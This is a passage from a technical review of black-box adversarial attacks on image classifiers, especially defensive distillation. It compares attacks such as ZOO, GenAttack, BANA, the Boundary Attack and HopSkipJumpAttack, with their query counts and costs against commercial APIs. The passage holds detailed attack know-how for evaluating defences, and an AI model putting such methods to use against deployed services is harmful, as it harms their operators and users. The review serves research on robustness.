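| 10 | 100 | 25 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 50 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 250 | about 1 in 21,000 |

Without noise, the attack would get almost no information at any of these temperatures. With noise at T = 5, it gets a useful gradient about every 65 steps, and more often as the gap shrinks. At T = 100, it might run for thousands of steps without getting one. These numbers are only illustrative, because real networks do not respond to large noise in such a regular way.

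Very high noise should also weaken the attack, because the average then covers images that have little in common with the original. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023), which studies how changes such as noise make adversarial examples transfer better, proves that gradients vary more smoothly as σ grows. Smoother gradients are easier to follow, but they contain less detail about the original image. σ therefore has to be large enough to reach unsaturated points but small enough that their gradients are still relevant.

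### Results with and without noise

The effect of the noise is clearest at T = 5, where the black-box attack reached the target about 20% of the time without noise. With σ = 0.4, Liu and colleagues report a success rate of over 85%. They tried values of σ from 0 to 1 and found that success fell again when σ was too large, because the loss no longer dropped below zero.

This difference is far too big to be due to chance. It shows that noise repairs much of the damage that saturation does to the log-probability loss, at least at a low temperature.

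Direct attacks became less successful as the temperature rose:

| Temperature of the attacked model | Success of the region-based attack |
|---|---|
| 5 | 86.6% |
| 10 | 64.4% |
| 20 | 55.5% |
| 70 | 42.2% |
| 100 | 26.6% |

For T = 100, the text gives a success rate of about 35% instead. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The same results table has an entry of 35.5% for examples made at T = 70 and tested at T = 100, so the figure in the text may come from the wrong row. It may also come from a separate run.

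The white-box version of the attack succeeded nearly every time on distilled CIFAR-10 networks across most of the temperature range. The two losses are equal in exact arithmetic, so if both attacks used the same ε, the distilled model's decision boundaries cannot explain the lower black-box success rates. The difference would have to come from the flat parts of the computed loss and how well the noise moves the input out of them.

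Liu and colleagues do not report whether they adjusted σ for each temperature. They chose 0.4 at T = 5 and suggest that the best value may differ at other temperatures. If they used 0.4 throughout, some of the decline could be due to a poor choice of noise.

The paper compares its attack with the saliency map attack, which does much worse. But saturation stops the saliency map attack almost completely, so nearly any attack that avoids saturation would beat it. Running the paper's attack without noise at every temperature would have been more informative, but the paper reports this only for T = 5. It also describes a model trained at T = 1 but gives no black-box result for it. That model's softmax should be no more saturated than an ordinary network's, so the result would have shown how often the attack succeeds when vanishing gradients are not the problem.

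### The bypass attack

Direct attacks on models distilled at a high temperature often failed, so Liu and colleagues tried what they call the bypass attack. The attacker runs the region-based attack on a model distilled at a low temperature, then submits the resulting images to the high-temperature model. This is a transfer attack that uses another distilled network in place of the substitute model.

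They made adversarial examples at five temperatures and tested them at eleven. The next table gives the results for five of the eleven, with direct attacks in bold.

| Examples made at | Tested at T = 5 | Tested at T = 10 | Tested at T = 20 | Tested at T = 70 | Tested at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | **86.6%** | 84.4% | 84.4% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| T = 10 | 64.4% | **64.4%** | 66.6% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
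| T = 20 | 46.6% | 48.8% | **55.5%** | 44.4% | 46.6% |
| T = 70 | 37.7% | 40.0% | 37.7% | **42.2%** | 35.5% |
| T = 100 | 26.6% | 31.1% | 24.4% | 24.4% | **26.6%** |

Success depends almost entirely on which model the attacker used to make the examples. Examples made on the T = 5 model succeeded in 77.7% to 86.6% of attempts across all eleven models. Those made on the T = 100 model succeeded in only 24.4% to 31.1%, and they did no better against the T = 5 model than against the T = 100 model.

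From left to right, the success rate falls slightly in the first row, from 86.6% to 78.8%, and shows little consistent pattern in the others. It falls by half or more down a column. A high temperature therefore mainly prevents the attacker from finding adversarial examples on that model, and does little to stop examples found on another model.

For the T = 100 model, the direct attack reached its target in 26.6% of attempts, while examples made against the T = 5 model reached it in 78.8%. If Liu and colleagues used the same ε in both cases, which they do not confirm, the T = 100 model had adversarial examples for at least 78.8% of the image and target pairs, and the direct attack missed most of them. The transfer results suggest that distilling at high temperatures makes the gradients less useful but hardly makes the networks more robust. Liu and colleagues instead conclude that these networks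 are too robust for the region-based attack.

These examples transferred unusually well. When Chen and colleagues moved examples from an undefended network to one distilled at T = 100 without raising the confidence parameter, about 1% worked. The models in the bypass test were probably more alike, since Liu and colleagues trained them all with the same architecture and method. A large ε would also help examples transfer.

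The noise may be another reason. Minimising the average loss favours images that keep the target label when their pixels change at random, and such images tend to lie further inside the target's region. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* uses noise for this purpose, on the reasoning that an example that still works after random changes should also work on a different network.

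### What the bypass attack assumes

The attacker needs probabilities from a low-temperature model that does the same task as the target. Liu and colleagues concede that the bypass attack is "not, strictly speaking, under black-box setting", because attackers usually do not have such a model.

They suggest several situations in which an attacker might have a low-temperature version of the classifier. A company could offer a low-temperature version to customers who want accuracy and a high-temperature version to those who want security. It could also raise the temperature step by step while looking for the best setting and leave the earlier versions available. Or it could upgrade an old low-temperature model, and the attacker could then use adversarial examples saved from before the upgrade.

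The first situation is rather unlikely, since defensive distillation reduced accuracy so little in the original tests that a company would have little reason to run a separate low-temperature version. The third is more realistic, because attackers can keep images for as long as they like. Raising the temperature of a deployed model would therefore not protect it against examples that already exist.

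An attacker with suitable training data does not need the company's old model. High-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network also fool a T = 100 model, but the images must change a lot. The bypass attack might need smaller changes, but Liu and colleagues report no distances for it.

### Missing information

The most important gap is that Liu and colleagues do not explain how an attacker who sees only probabilities would get the gradient of the loss, which Adam needs at every step. There are two main possibilities.

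The attacker could estimate the gradient by querying the model. The simplest method raises and lowers each input value slightly and compares the results, which takes two queries per value. A single step would then take 1,568 queries for an MNIST image and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, and 1,000 steps would take about 1.6 million and 6.1 million queries, respectively. *ZOO* uses this kind of estimate but describes it as impractical for large images without shortcuts. It reports that one full gradient for an ImageNet network takes 536,406 evaluations of the model.

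The software could instead have computed the gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers of the network. The white-box attack gets its gradients this way, and TensorFlow, which Liu and colleagues used, does it automatically. But backpropagation requires all of the model's parameters, and an attacker who has those can compute the logits and run the more successful white-box attack.

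Backpropagation seems more likely. They report neither query counts nor the number of steps, both of which would matter a great deal if every gradient required thousands of queries. When discussing the bypass attack, they explain that "black-box" only means using the output probabilities instead of the results of inner layers. They also describe the attack without noise as the white-box attack with probabilities in place of logits. This evidence isn't conclusive, but it suggests that they changed only the loss.

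If so, the success rates measure how well an attacker can optimise through a saturated softmax, not what someone could achieve against an online service. *ZOO* explicitly excludes backpropagation through the target from its definition of a black-box attack, so by that standard the region-based attack would be a white-box attack with an unnecessary restriction. The bypass results would still be evidence against the high-temperature models, because testing a finished image on them requires only their labels.

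Liu and colleagues also do not state which dataset they used for the black-box results. They trained distilled models on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the same ε would mean something very different on each. They do not give the value of ε or the average distortion either. If the black-box attack could change each pixel by 50 grey levels, rather than the 9 or so that the white-box attack needed on CIFAR-10, an 86.6% success rate would be much less impressive. The paper's adversarial examples from both datasets come from the white-box attack, so they don't show how much the black-box attack changed an image.

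### How many images were behind the table

The table of results also suggests a very small sample. Liu and colleagues describe testing 1,000 images per dataset with nine target classes each, which makes 9,000 attempts per dataset. But every entry in the table matches a fraction with a denominator of 90, if the decimals were truncated instead of rounded. For example, 0.866 is 78/90, 0.844 is 76/90 and 0.788 is 71/90. With 9,000 attempts, all 55 entries would be extremely unlikely to match such fractions by chance.

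The most likely explanation is that they attacked ten images, each with nine targets. The 86.6% success rate would then have a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points.

The other four rows may be based on even fewer images. All 44 of their entries also match fractions with a denominator of 45, which suggests five images with nine targets each. If so, the standard errors are about 7 percentage points, and the direct success rates at T = 10 and T = 20 are 29 and 25 out of 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two figures for T = 100, 26.6% in the table and about 35% in the text, would differ by only four successes.

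This is an inference from the printed decimals. The real uncertainty may be larger than these standard errors, because some images are easier to attack than others, so nine attempts on the same image are not independent. If Liu and colleagues chose σ = 0.4 using the same images, the result at T = 5 is also slightly too favourable.

The main pattern still holds. The fall from 86.6% to 26.6% is much too large to be a sampling error, and so is the difference between 26.6% and 78.8% for the T = 100 model. The smaller differences between neighbouring temperatures mean little.

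### Examples that survive noise

Liu and colleagues also claim that their adversarial examples keep the target label when a defender adds noise to them, as long as that noise is no stronger than the noise used in the attack. They write that the success rate can be as high as it is without noise, but they give no figures.

Averaging the loss plausibly makes the examples somewhat resistant to noise. However, the attack stops as soon as the loss is no longer positive. Even if it checks the noisy image, one noisy copy with the target label does not guarantee that most other copies have it. Testing the claim would have required classifying many noisy copies of each finished example.

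According to the survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), He and colleagues designed another attack, OptMargin, to find low-distortion adversarial examples that survive small random changes, and these examples got past region-based classification. Region-based attacks might also get past this defence, since it counts votes from points around the image, but Liu's team did not test this.

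### Whether it was the first

Liu and colleagues describe their attack as the first attempt to make adversarial examples with access only to a distilled network's output probabilities. They also write that distilled networks could withstand all published attacks in the black-box setting.

The broader statement is wrong, because the substitute attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* had already fooled distilled networks using only their predicted labels, and Carlini and Wagner had fooled one without querying it. Liu's team cites Carlini and Wagner's paper and discusses its confidence parameter, but not its transfer attack on distilled networks. The team does not cite the substitute attack paper.

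The region-based attack may have been the first direct black-box attack on a distilled network, provided its gradients were estimated from queries. Earlier black-box attacks on distilled networks used a second model, whereas this one works directly on the target's probabilities. *ZOO* already had a method for doing that with queries alone, but Liu and colleagues point out that it was not designed for distilled networks. If Liu and colleagues used backpropagation to get their gradients, the region-based attack was not a black-box attack in the usual sense.

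### Later attacks

No published replication of the region-based attack seems to exist, and the missing details would make an exact one difficult. The closest independent check is *A Black-box Attack on Neural Networks Based on Swarm Evolutionary Algorithm* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019), by another team with a similar name. It describes BANA, a gradient-free method that also attacks distilled networks using only their probabilities.

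BANA starts with a population of slightly altered copies of an image. In each round it mixes pairs of copies, adds Gaussian noise to some of the pixels and keeps the copies with the best scores. The score gives priority to reaching the target class, and counts the distance from the original mainly once a copy has the target label. The team made 900 targeted attempts on each MNIST model. On models distilled at T = 10, the results were:

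| Distilled model | Targeted success | Average L2 distance | Average L2 distance without distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.78% | 7.93 | 5.04 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 100% | 8.33 | 7.60 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 99.89% | 4.18 | 2.33 |

These success rates are much higher than the region-based attack's 64.4% at the same temperature. But BANA does not limit distortion, and it changed the images a great deal. The paper compares its distances directly with Carlini and Wagner's, which implies that pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, an L2 distance of 8.33 spread evenly over an MNIST image changes every pixel by about 76 grey levels. Papernot and McDaniel had found that the original digit begins to disappear beyond a distance of about 5.

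BANA used 100 copies for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10, over 200 rounds. If each copy takes one query per round, an attempt needs about 20,000 queries on MNIST and 40,000 on CIFAR-10, far fewer than the simplest gradient estimates would need over a long run.

The BANA team suggests that their attack works because its randomness produces a different adversarial example each time. That alone does not explain how the attack gets past a saturated output, because its score uses the difference between two probabilities, without a logarithm, and so is flat wherever one probability is 1 and the target's is 0. A more likely reason is that some of the thousands of noisy copies land where the output is less saturated, and the selection step keeps them. The noise in the region-based attack probably helps in much the same way.

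BANA therefore supports the general claim that an attacker can get past moderate distillation using only the model's output probabilities. It does not test the averaged loss or a model distilled at a high temperature, where the region-based attack was least effective.

A later attack on other defences also searches a region. In *NATTACK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) looked for a probability distribution over a small region around the image whose samples are likely to be adversarial examples. Their attack does not use the network's internal layers or weights. They tested it on two undefended networks and 13 defended ones, and in most cases it did better than the best existing attacks, including white-box ones.

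## Estimating gradients from queried probabilities

An attacker who cannot compute a gradient can estimate it by changing the image slightly and comparing the probabilities the model returns before and after. This takes many queries, but it requires neither the network's parameters nor a substitute model. However, a distilled model often returns the same probabilities for both versions of the image, so the estimate is zero even though the logits have changed.

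### One pixel at a time

The attack in *ZOO* estimates how fast the loss f changes with input value i by sending two queries:

ĝᵢ = (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else, so the two images differ in only one value. The attack minimises the same sum as the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, but with log probabilities in place of logits. For a smooth loss, the estimate's error shrinks with the square of the step h.

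All the experiments used a step of 0.0001, about a fortieth of a grey level. An ordinary image file cannot store such a small change, so the attacker must be able to submit unrounded pixel values.

Estimating one full gradient takes two queries per input value, or 1,568 for an MNIST image and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the same study ran for up to 1,000 steps for each of up to nine values of c. With estimated gradients, that could take about 14 million queries per image on MNIST and 55 million on CIFAR-10.

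ZOO saves queries by estimating only part of the gradient at each step. It picks 128 input values at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their slopes, and updates only those values with Adam. One more query, on the unchanged image, also gives the second derivatives, but a version that used them was usually slower. With the settings in the paper, an attempt takes at most 6.9 million queries on MNIST and 2.3 million on CIFAR-10.

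The next table shows the results of 900 targeted attempts on each undefended network.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST L2 | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, white-box | 100% | 2.01 | 100% | 0.38 |
| ZOO | 98.9% | 1.99 | 96.8% | 0.40 |
| Carlini–Wagner on a substitute | 26.7% | 5.27 | 5.3% | 5.74 |

ZOO's distances are almost the same as the white-box attack's, so estimated gradients can be nearly as useful as exact ones when the output is not saturated.

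An ImageNet photograph has 268,203 input values, so ZOO searches for a smaller pattern, 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarges it to cover the image. This made the model misclassify 88.9% of images within 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries, per image. One difficult targeted attack, which made the model label a bagel as a grand piano, needed about 3.9 million queries and a pattern that grew during the attack. *AutoZOOM* (2018) also searches a smaller space, and reports mean query counts at least 93% below ZOO's.

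### Many pixels at once

An attacker can also change every pixel at random and measure the combined effect. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) does this with natural evolution strategies, a general method for optimising without derivatives. The method estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average of L(x + σu) over random Gaussian noise u.

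To see why this needs no derivative of L, write θ = x + σu for the noisy image. Its probability density π(θ) is proportional to exp(−‖θ − x‖²/2σ²). Moving x changes how likely each noisy image is, but not the loss at that image. The density changes at the rate

∇ₓπ(θ) = π(θ) · (θ − x)/σ² = π(θ) · u/σ

The gradient of the smoothed loss is therefore

∇L_σ(x) = average over u of L(x + σu) · u/σ

The right-hand side contains only values of L, which the attacker can get from queries. In practice the attacker uses n random directions and queries both sides of the image along each one:

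g = (1/2nσ) · Σᵢ (L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)) · uᵢ

Using pairs reduces the random error, because whatever the two answers have in common cancels.

Ilyas and colleagues used this method to estimate the gradient of the target class's probability, with σ = 0.001 and 50 queries per estimate. They then moved each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of the estimate's sign, keeping the image inside the ε-neighbourhood. On an undefended ImageNet network with ε = 0.05, the attack made the network predict a randomly chosen target class for 99.2% of 1,000 images, using a median of 11,550 queries.

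Each of these estimates is very poor. With 25 random directions in a 268,203-dimensional space, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.01. The attack can still work because the errors are mostly random and tend to cancel over hundreds of steps, while the small component along the true gradient adds up.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a closely related method from 1992, replaces the Gaussian noise with a random choice of +1 or −1 for each pixel, so every pixel moves by the same amount. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) turned it into an attack for testing defences. They also tried the other two estimators and concluded that the choice mattered relatively little.

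The PixelDefend defence cleans each image through a long optimisation before the network classifies it. Exact gradients vanish as they pass back through this process. SPSA reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to about 10%, with changes of up to 8 grey levels.

These tests do not show that SPSA would defeat a distilled model through its probabilities, because their loss used the logits. However, Uesato and colleagues pointed out that lowering the entropy of the softmax, which makes its output more certain, can stop gradient attacks without removing any adversarial examples. Defensive distillation lowers this entropy when the temperature returns to 1.

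### When both answers are 1.000000

Suppose an ordinary two-class network gives the correct class a logit lead of 10, and brightening one pixel reduces this lead at a rate of 1 per unit of brightness. Distillation at T = 5 multiplies both numbers by 5, giving a lead of 50 and a rate of 5. The table shows the target class's probability when the attacker brightens the pixel by h and when the attacker darkens it by h, and the rate the attacker would calculate.

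| Model and output | h | Pixel brighter | Pixel darker | Estimated rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ten decimals | 0.0001 | 0.0000454024 | 0.0000453933 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Ordinary, six decimals | 0.0001 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary, six decimals | 0.05 | 0.000048 | 0.000043 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Distilled, six decimals | 0.05 | 0.000000 | 0.000000 | 0 | 5 |
| Distilled, unrounded | 0.05 | 2.5 × 10⁻²² | 1.5 × 10⁻²² | 5.0 | 5 |

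In the fourth row, both queries return 1.000000 for the correct class, so their difference is zero. Taking logarithms does not help, because both losses are infinite, or equal if the attacker adds a small constant to each probability.

Rounding can also defeat the attack on the undefended network, as the second row shows, but a larger step restores the estimate there. On the distilled model, even changing this pixel from black to white would reduce the lead only from 50 to 45, and the target's probability would still round to zero.

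ZOO argues that rough gradient estimates are good enough because the fast gradient sign method needs only the sign of each slope. That argument does not cover slopes of zero, which have no sign. If all the estimated slopes are zero, Adam makes no updates, so an attack that starts at the original image leaves it unchanged.

### More digits, wider noise and other starting points

When probabilities are rounded to six decimal places, the target's probability appears as nonzero if the logit gap is below about 14.5. Each extra decimal place raises this limit by 2.3. The limit is about 104 for unrounded single-precision numbers and about 745 for double precision.

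These limits also determine how close to the class boundary the attacker must be. Suppose the boundary is at an L2 distance of 2 from the original image, roughly the average for targeted attacks on MNIST, and the gap shrinks steadily on the way there. The next table gives the greatest distance from the boundary at which the attacker can still see the target's probability.

| Temperature | Gap at the original image | Six decimals | Single precision | Double precision |
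|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.9 | 21 | 149 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.58 | 4.2 | 30 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 1.5 |

If the figure is above 2, the attacker can start from the original image. At T = 20, for example, this works in double precision but not in single precision. A higher temperature narrows the visible zone but never removes it, because the two leading classes have equal probabilities at the boundary.

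Wider noise may reach this zone by chance. In the T = 5 example, noise with σ = 0.001 shifts the gap of 50 with a standard deviation of only 0.025. At σ = 0.4, the level that worked best for the region-based attack, the standard deviation is 10. If probabilities are reported to six decimals, about one query in 5,200 would then return a target probability above zero. An attacker who uses 50 queries per estimate would get a non-zero estimate about once in a hundred tries. Like the earlier estimates for the region-based attack, these figures indicate only the scale of the problem.

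Starting near the decision boundary is more reliable. Ilyas and colleagues designed an attack for services that report only the top few classes. It starts from an image of the target class, and so approaches the boundary from that class's side. It then alternates between shrinking the permitted distance from the original image, while keeping the target class among those reported, and raising the target class's probability.

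If the service reports only the top class, the attack keeps the image classified as the target throughout. On a distilled model, the target's probability would be 1.000000 at the start, and the estimated gradient would be zero. But shrinking the permitted distance from the original image pushes the adversarial image towards the decision boundary, where the probabilities begin to change. Ilyas and colleagues tested this attack only on undefended classifiers, so its success against distillation is a prediction.

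An attacker who does not need the result to resemble a particular photograph has a much wider choice of starting points. In *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2018) start from a plain grey image and use natural evolution strategies to reach any chosen ImageNet class. The attack always succeeded on an undefended network and took 1,701 queries on average. A distilled model might be less certain about a grey image than about a clear digit, but the resulting image would not be an adversarial example in the usual sense because it has no original to resemble.

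### Searching without a gradient

Some score-based attacks only compare candidate inputs and keep the better ones. The simplest is random search, which *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes in its review of existing attacks. The attacker tries a random change to the input and keeps it if the correct class's probability falls. If the probability prints as 1.000000 both before and after the change, the attacker cannot tell whether it helped.

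*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm with just six altered copies of the image. Each copy's score is the log probability of the target class minus the log of the other classes' total probability. Each generation keeps the best copy unchanged and replaces the others with mixtures of two parent copies, plus random changes. The attack stops as soon as the network assigns the target label to a copy within a fixed distance ε of the original image.

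On undefended networks, GenAttack's median query count was 996 on MNIST and 804 on CIFAR-10, against 2,118,222 and 2,064,798 for ZOO. These figures probably exaggerate the difference. ZOO's CIFAR-10 count is close to the 2.3 million queries that its settings allow, which suggests that it includes queries used to reduce distortion after the first success, whereas GenAttack is not designed to reduce distortion below ε.

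Alzantot and colleagues also argue that an attack that doesn't use gradients is immune to defences that hide gradients. They tested three defences that process the image before the network classifies it. One drops random pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest, and GenAttack got past it on 70% of CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, GenAttack succeeded 95% of the time against a defence that stores fewer brightness levels and 89% against one that applies JPEG compression, while ZOO succeeded 8% and 0% of the time.

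The size of the changes may explain this better than the absence of a gradient. Removing three of the eight bits per colour leaves levels about 8 grey levels apart, so ZOO's step of a fortieth of a grey level almost never alters the processed image. GenAttack changes pixels by several grey levels at a time. SPSA does estimate gradients, and it still reduced the accuracy of a JPEG-defended ImageNet network to 0%. (That test was untargeted, which makes it easier.)

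On a distilled model, larger changes help only if some of them reach an unsaturated point. Until then, all six of GenAttack's copies could have a target probability of zero and the same score, so selection would be random. The paper does not test this.

BANA, the swarm-based attack of Liu, Luo and colleagues, worked on distilled models, probably because the output probabilities were less saturated for some of its noisy copies of the input. If the probabilities were completely saturated for every copy, the attack's score would simply favour the copies closest to the original. Less saturation is plausible at T = 10 because distillation multiplies the logits by less than T in practice.

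Besides the targeted attacks, Liu, Luo and colleagues ran 900 untargeted ones on each model:

| Model | Success at T = 10 | Average L2 at T = 10 | Average L2 without distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.89% | 2.91 | 2.48 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 100% | 3.99 | 3.90 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 100% | 1.26 | 0.82 |

The BANA paper describes its distances as slightly larger than Carlini and Wagner's, but it compares untargeted results with averages that Carlini and Wagner measured for random target classes. The difference is much larger for BANA's targeted attacks. On distilled convolutional models, their average distance was nearly four times Carlini and Wagner's on MNIST and seven times on CIFAR-10.

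### Which attacks researchers ran on distilled models

Most of these attacks have no result on defensive distillation in the papers that introduced them.

| Attack | Targeted attacks on undefended models | Attacks on distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 98% on MNIST, median 2,118,222 queries | Not tested |
| Natural evolution strategies | 99.2% on ImageNet, median 11,550 queries | Not tested |
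| SPSA | No comparable figure | Not tested |
| GenAttack | 100% on MNIST, median 996 queries | Not tested |
| BANA | 100% on MNIST, about 20,000 queries | 99.78% to 100% on MNIST at T = 10, about 20,000 queries |
| Region-based attack | Not tested with probabilities | 26.6% to 86.6% at T = 5 to 100, queries not reported |

The figures for ZOO come from Alzantot and colleagues, and BANA's query counts follow from its population size and number of rounds.

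The lack of a ZOO result on distilled networks is surprising, because ZOO's five inventors trained such networks at eleven temperatures for their paper *EAD* in the same year. They describe distillation as a typical case of gradient masking and note that researchers still used it as a baseline defence. The example commands in IBM's public code, *ZOO-Attack*, run the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, none of which are distilled.

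The evidence that score-based queries can defeat distillation comes mainly from BANA, which was tested at one moderate temperature and produced large distortions. ZOO's high success rates on ordinary networks do not carry over to distilled ones, because its tiny steps depend on small output differences that saturation removes.

### Services that charge, withhold or disturb the scores

In 2018, Clarifai's image-recognition service charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, ZOO's median of 2.1 million queries on MNIST would cost over $5,000 per image. The 11,550 queries used by natural evolution strategies would cost about $22, and GenAttack's 996 would be free.

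Attacks need more queries when most of the probabilities are withheld, but they still work. When Ilyas and colleagues could see only the top class and its probability, their attack on the ImageNet network succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries. They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned a varying number of labels with scores that did not add up to 1. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced an image that looked like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. No pixel differed from the original photograph of the skiers by more than 0.1.

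*Random Logit Scaling* proposes multiplying the logits by a random factor to mislead score-based attacks. Distillation also enlarges the logits, but the enlargement is fixed after training. If each query gets its own factor, two queries on the same image can return different probabilities. With a logit gap of 10 and factors of 1.0 and 1.1, the attacker would see gaps of 10 and 11. At ZOO's step size, that difference would produce a slope estimate of 5,000, whatever the true slope is.

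An attacker could average many queries or take larger steps to distinguish the real change in the gap from the random scaling. As long as the scaling factor is positive, it also leaves every label unchanged, so every adversarial example still works. The defence would therefore not affect an attacker who uses only the labels.

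## Label-only attacks and their query counts

Like random scaling, defensive distillation changes the size of the logits but not their order, so it hides nothing from an attacker who reads only the labels. Dividing every logit of a distilled network by 100 before the softmax keeps the probabilities from saturating but leaves the labels unchanged.

Saturation can't make a label-only attack any harder, because the attack chooses each query using only random numbers and the labels it has already received. If two networks give every input the same label and differ only in saturation, an attack using the same random numbers would send both the same queries. It would find the same adversarial example after the same number of queries.

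Any remaining difficulty must come from where the boundaries between classes lie and how they curve. Distillation could change both because it trains a new network. Label-only attacks can measure the effect without interference from saturation.

### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2017, starts far from the original image and works inwards. For an untargeted attack, the starting image is random noise, redrawn until the model gives it a label other than the original's. For a targeted attack, it is any image that the model assigns to the target class. The attack then repeats three steps:

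1. Add a small random change, adjusted so that the distance from the original stays the same. This moves the image sideways, along a sphere centred on the original.
2. Query the model. If the image still has the wrong label, move it slightly towards the original.
3. Query again, and keep the new image only if the wrong label has survived.

The attack adjusts the size of both steps. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. The attack shortens the step when far fewer do and lengthens it when half or more do. It adjusts the inward step in a similar way. The inward step has to shrink as the image approaches the closest point the attack can reach, and the attack has converged when this step is almost zero.

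Progress is slow because each inward step is small. If every successful step shortens the distance by 1%, halving the distance takes 69 successful steps. The attack also uses little information from rejected steps, since it discards each one and tries another at random.

Brendel and colleagues ran the untargeted attack on ordinary and distilled networks, using Carlini and Wagner's architectures and training code. They reported the median squared change per input value. The other rows of the table give this figure in more familiar units.

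| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median squared change | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Square root | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.0024 | 0.0036 |
| Square root in grey levels | 15.3 | 16.5 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| L2 distance for the whole image | 1.68 | 1.81 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The fast gradient sign method failed on both distilled networks in the same test.

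Brendel and colleagues describe the changes for distilled and undistilled networks as "fairly similar". That is reasonable for MNIST, where distillation increased the distance by 8%. On CIFAR-10 it increased the distance by about half, which is hard to call similar in relative terms, but the absolute difference is about a third of a grey level, far too small to be a useful defence.

The increase on CIFAR-10 is probably not an artifact of this attack, because distillation also raised the L2 distance more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST in both earlier white-box comparisons at T = 100. The Boundary Attack never uses the logits, so its result makes it less likely that the white-box increases occurred because large logits made that attack less precise. Distillation may therefore have moved the CIFAR-10 boundaries slightly further from the images. But all three comparisons used much the same architecture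 and training method, so the effect might not appear in other networks.

An attacker who has to upload ordinary image files would need to make larger changes to the images to fool either CIFAR-10 network, because these files store pixel values only as whole numbers.

The attack is reliable but needs many queries. Ten runs on the same image produced essentially two different adversarial examples, at similar distances from the original. On an undefended ImageNet network, the attack took an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, measured over 20 images. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 evaluations of the network and as many gradient computations. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 1.2 million queries would cost about $2,900.

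Most attackers would not need to wait for convergence. In one targeted example, the image clearly showed a cat after about 10,000 queries, but the model still labelled it a Dalmatian. Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, which recognised brands and celebrities, using only the name that the service returned. A few of the changes were as small as those on ImageNet networks, but most had a mean squared size between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², or roughly 8 to 25 grey levels per pixel, which left slightly visible noise in some images.

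### HopSkipJumpAttack

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a way to learn from the failed steps too. (This is a different Chen from the first author of *EAD*.) Their attack also starts from a misclassified image, but it uses labels to estimate which direction leads away from the boundary. Each round has three parts:

1. **Binary search.** The attack queries the midpoint between the misclassified image and the original, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. It ends just on the misclassified side.
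2. **Direction estimate.** It sends many slightly altered copies of this image and records which ones have the wrong label.
3. **Step.** It moves the image in the estimated direction, deeper into the misclassified region. The next binary search starts from there and usually meets the boundary closer to the original.

For the second part, let φ be +1 if a copy has the wrong label and −1 if it does not. With B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1, and a small probe length δ, the estimate is

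direction = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δ·u_b) · u_b

To see why this works in two dimensions, suppose the boundary is a vertical line with the misclassified region to its right. A probe in the direction (0.6, 0.8) lands on the right, so the attack keeps it unchanged. A probe in the direction (−0.8, 0.6) lands on the left, so the attack reverses it to (0.8, −0.6). The sum is (1.4, 0.2), which points almost straight to the right. With more probes, the vertical parts tend to cancel while the horizontal parts add up.

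Labels reveal surprisingly much at the boundary. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive an approximate formula for the accuracy of the estimate. For a flat boundary and n probes in d dimensions, it gives

cosine of the angle to the true direction ≈ 1/√(1 + π(d − 1)/2n)

With 100 probes, this is about 0.27 for an MNIST image and 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image. If the attacker knew the exact slope along each probe instead of only its sign, the factor π/2 would disappear but the MNIST figure would rise only to about 0.34.

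The binary search never ends exactly on the boundary, so slightly more than half of the probes tend to have the wrong label. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average of φ from each answer. They set the probe length to the current distance divided by the number of input values. For an MNIST image at an L2 distance of 2, that is about a fortieth of a grey level per pixel, roughly the size of ZOO's steps. These steps are still useful on a distilled model because HopSkipJumpAttack takes them at the boundary, where they can change the label. As with ZOO, the service must accept unrounded pixel values.

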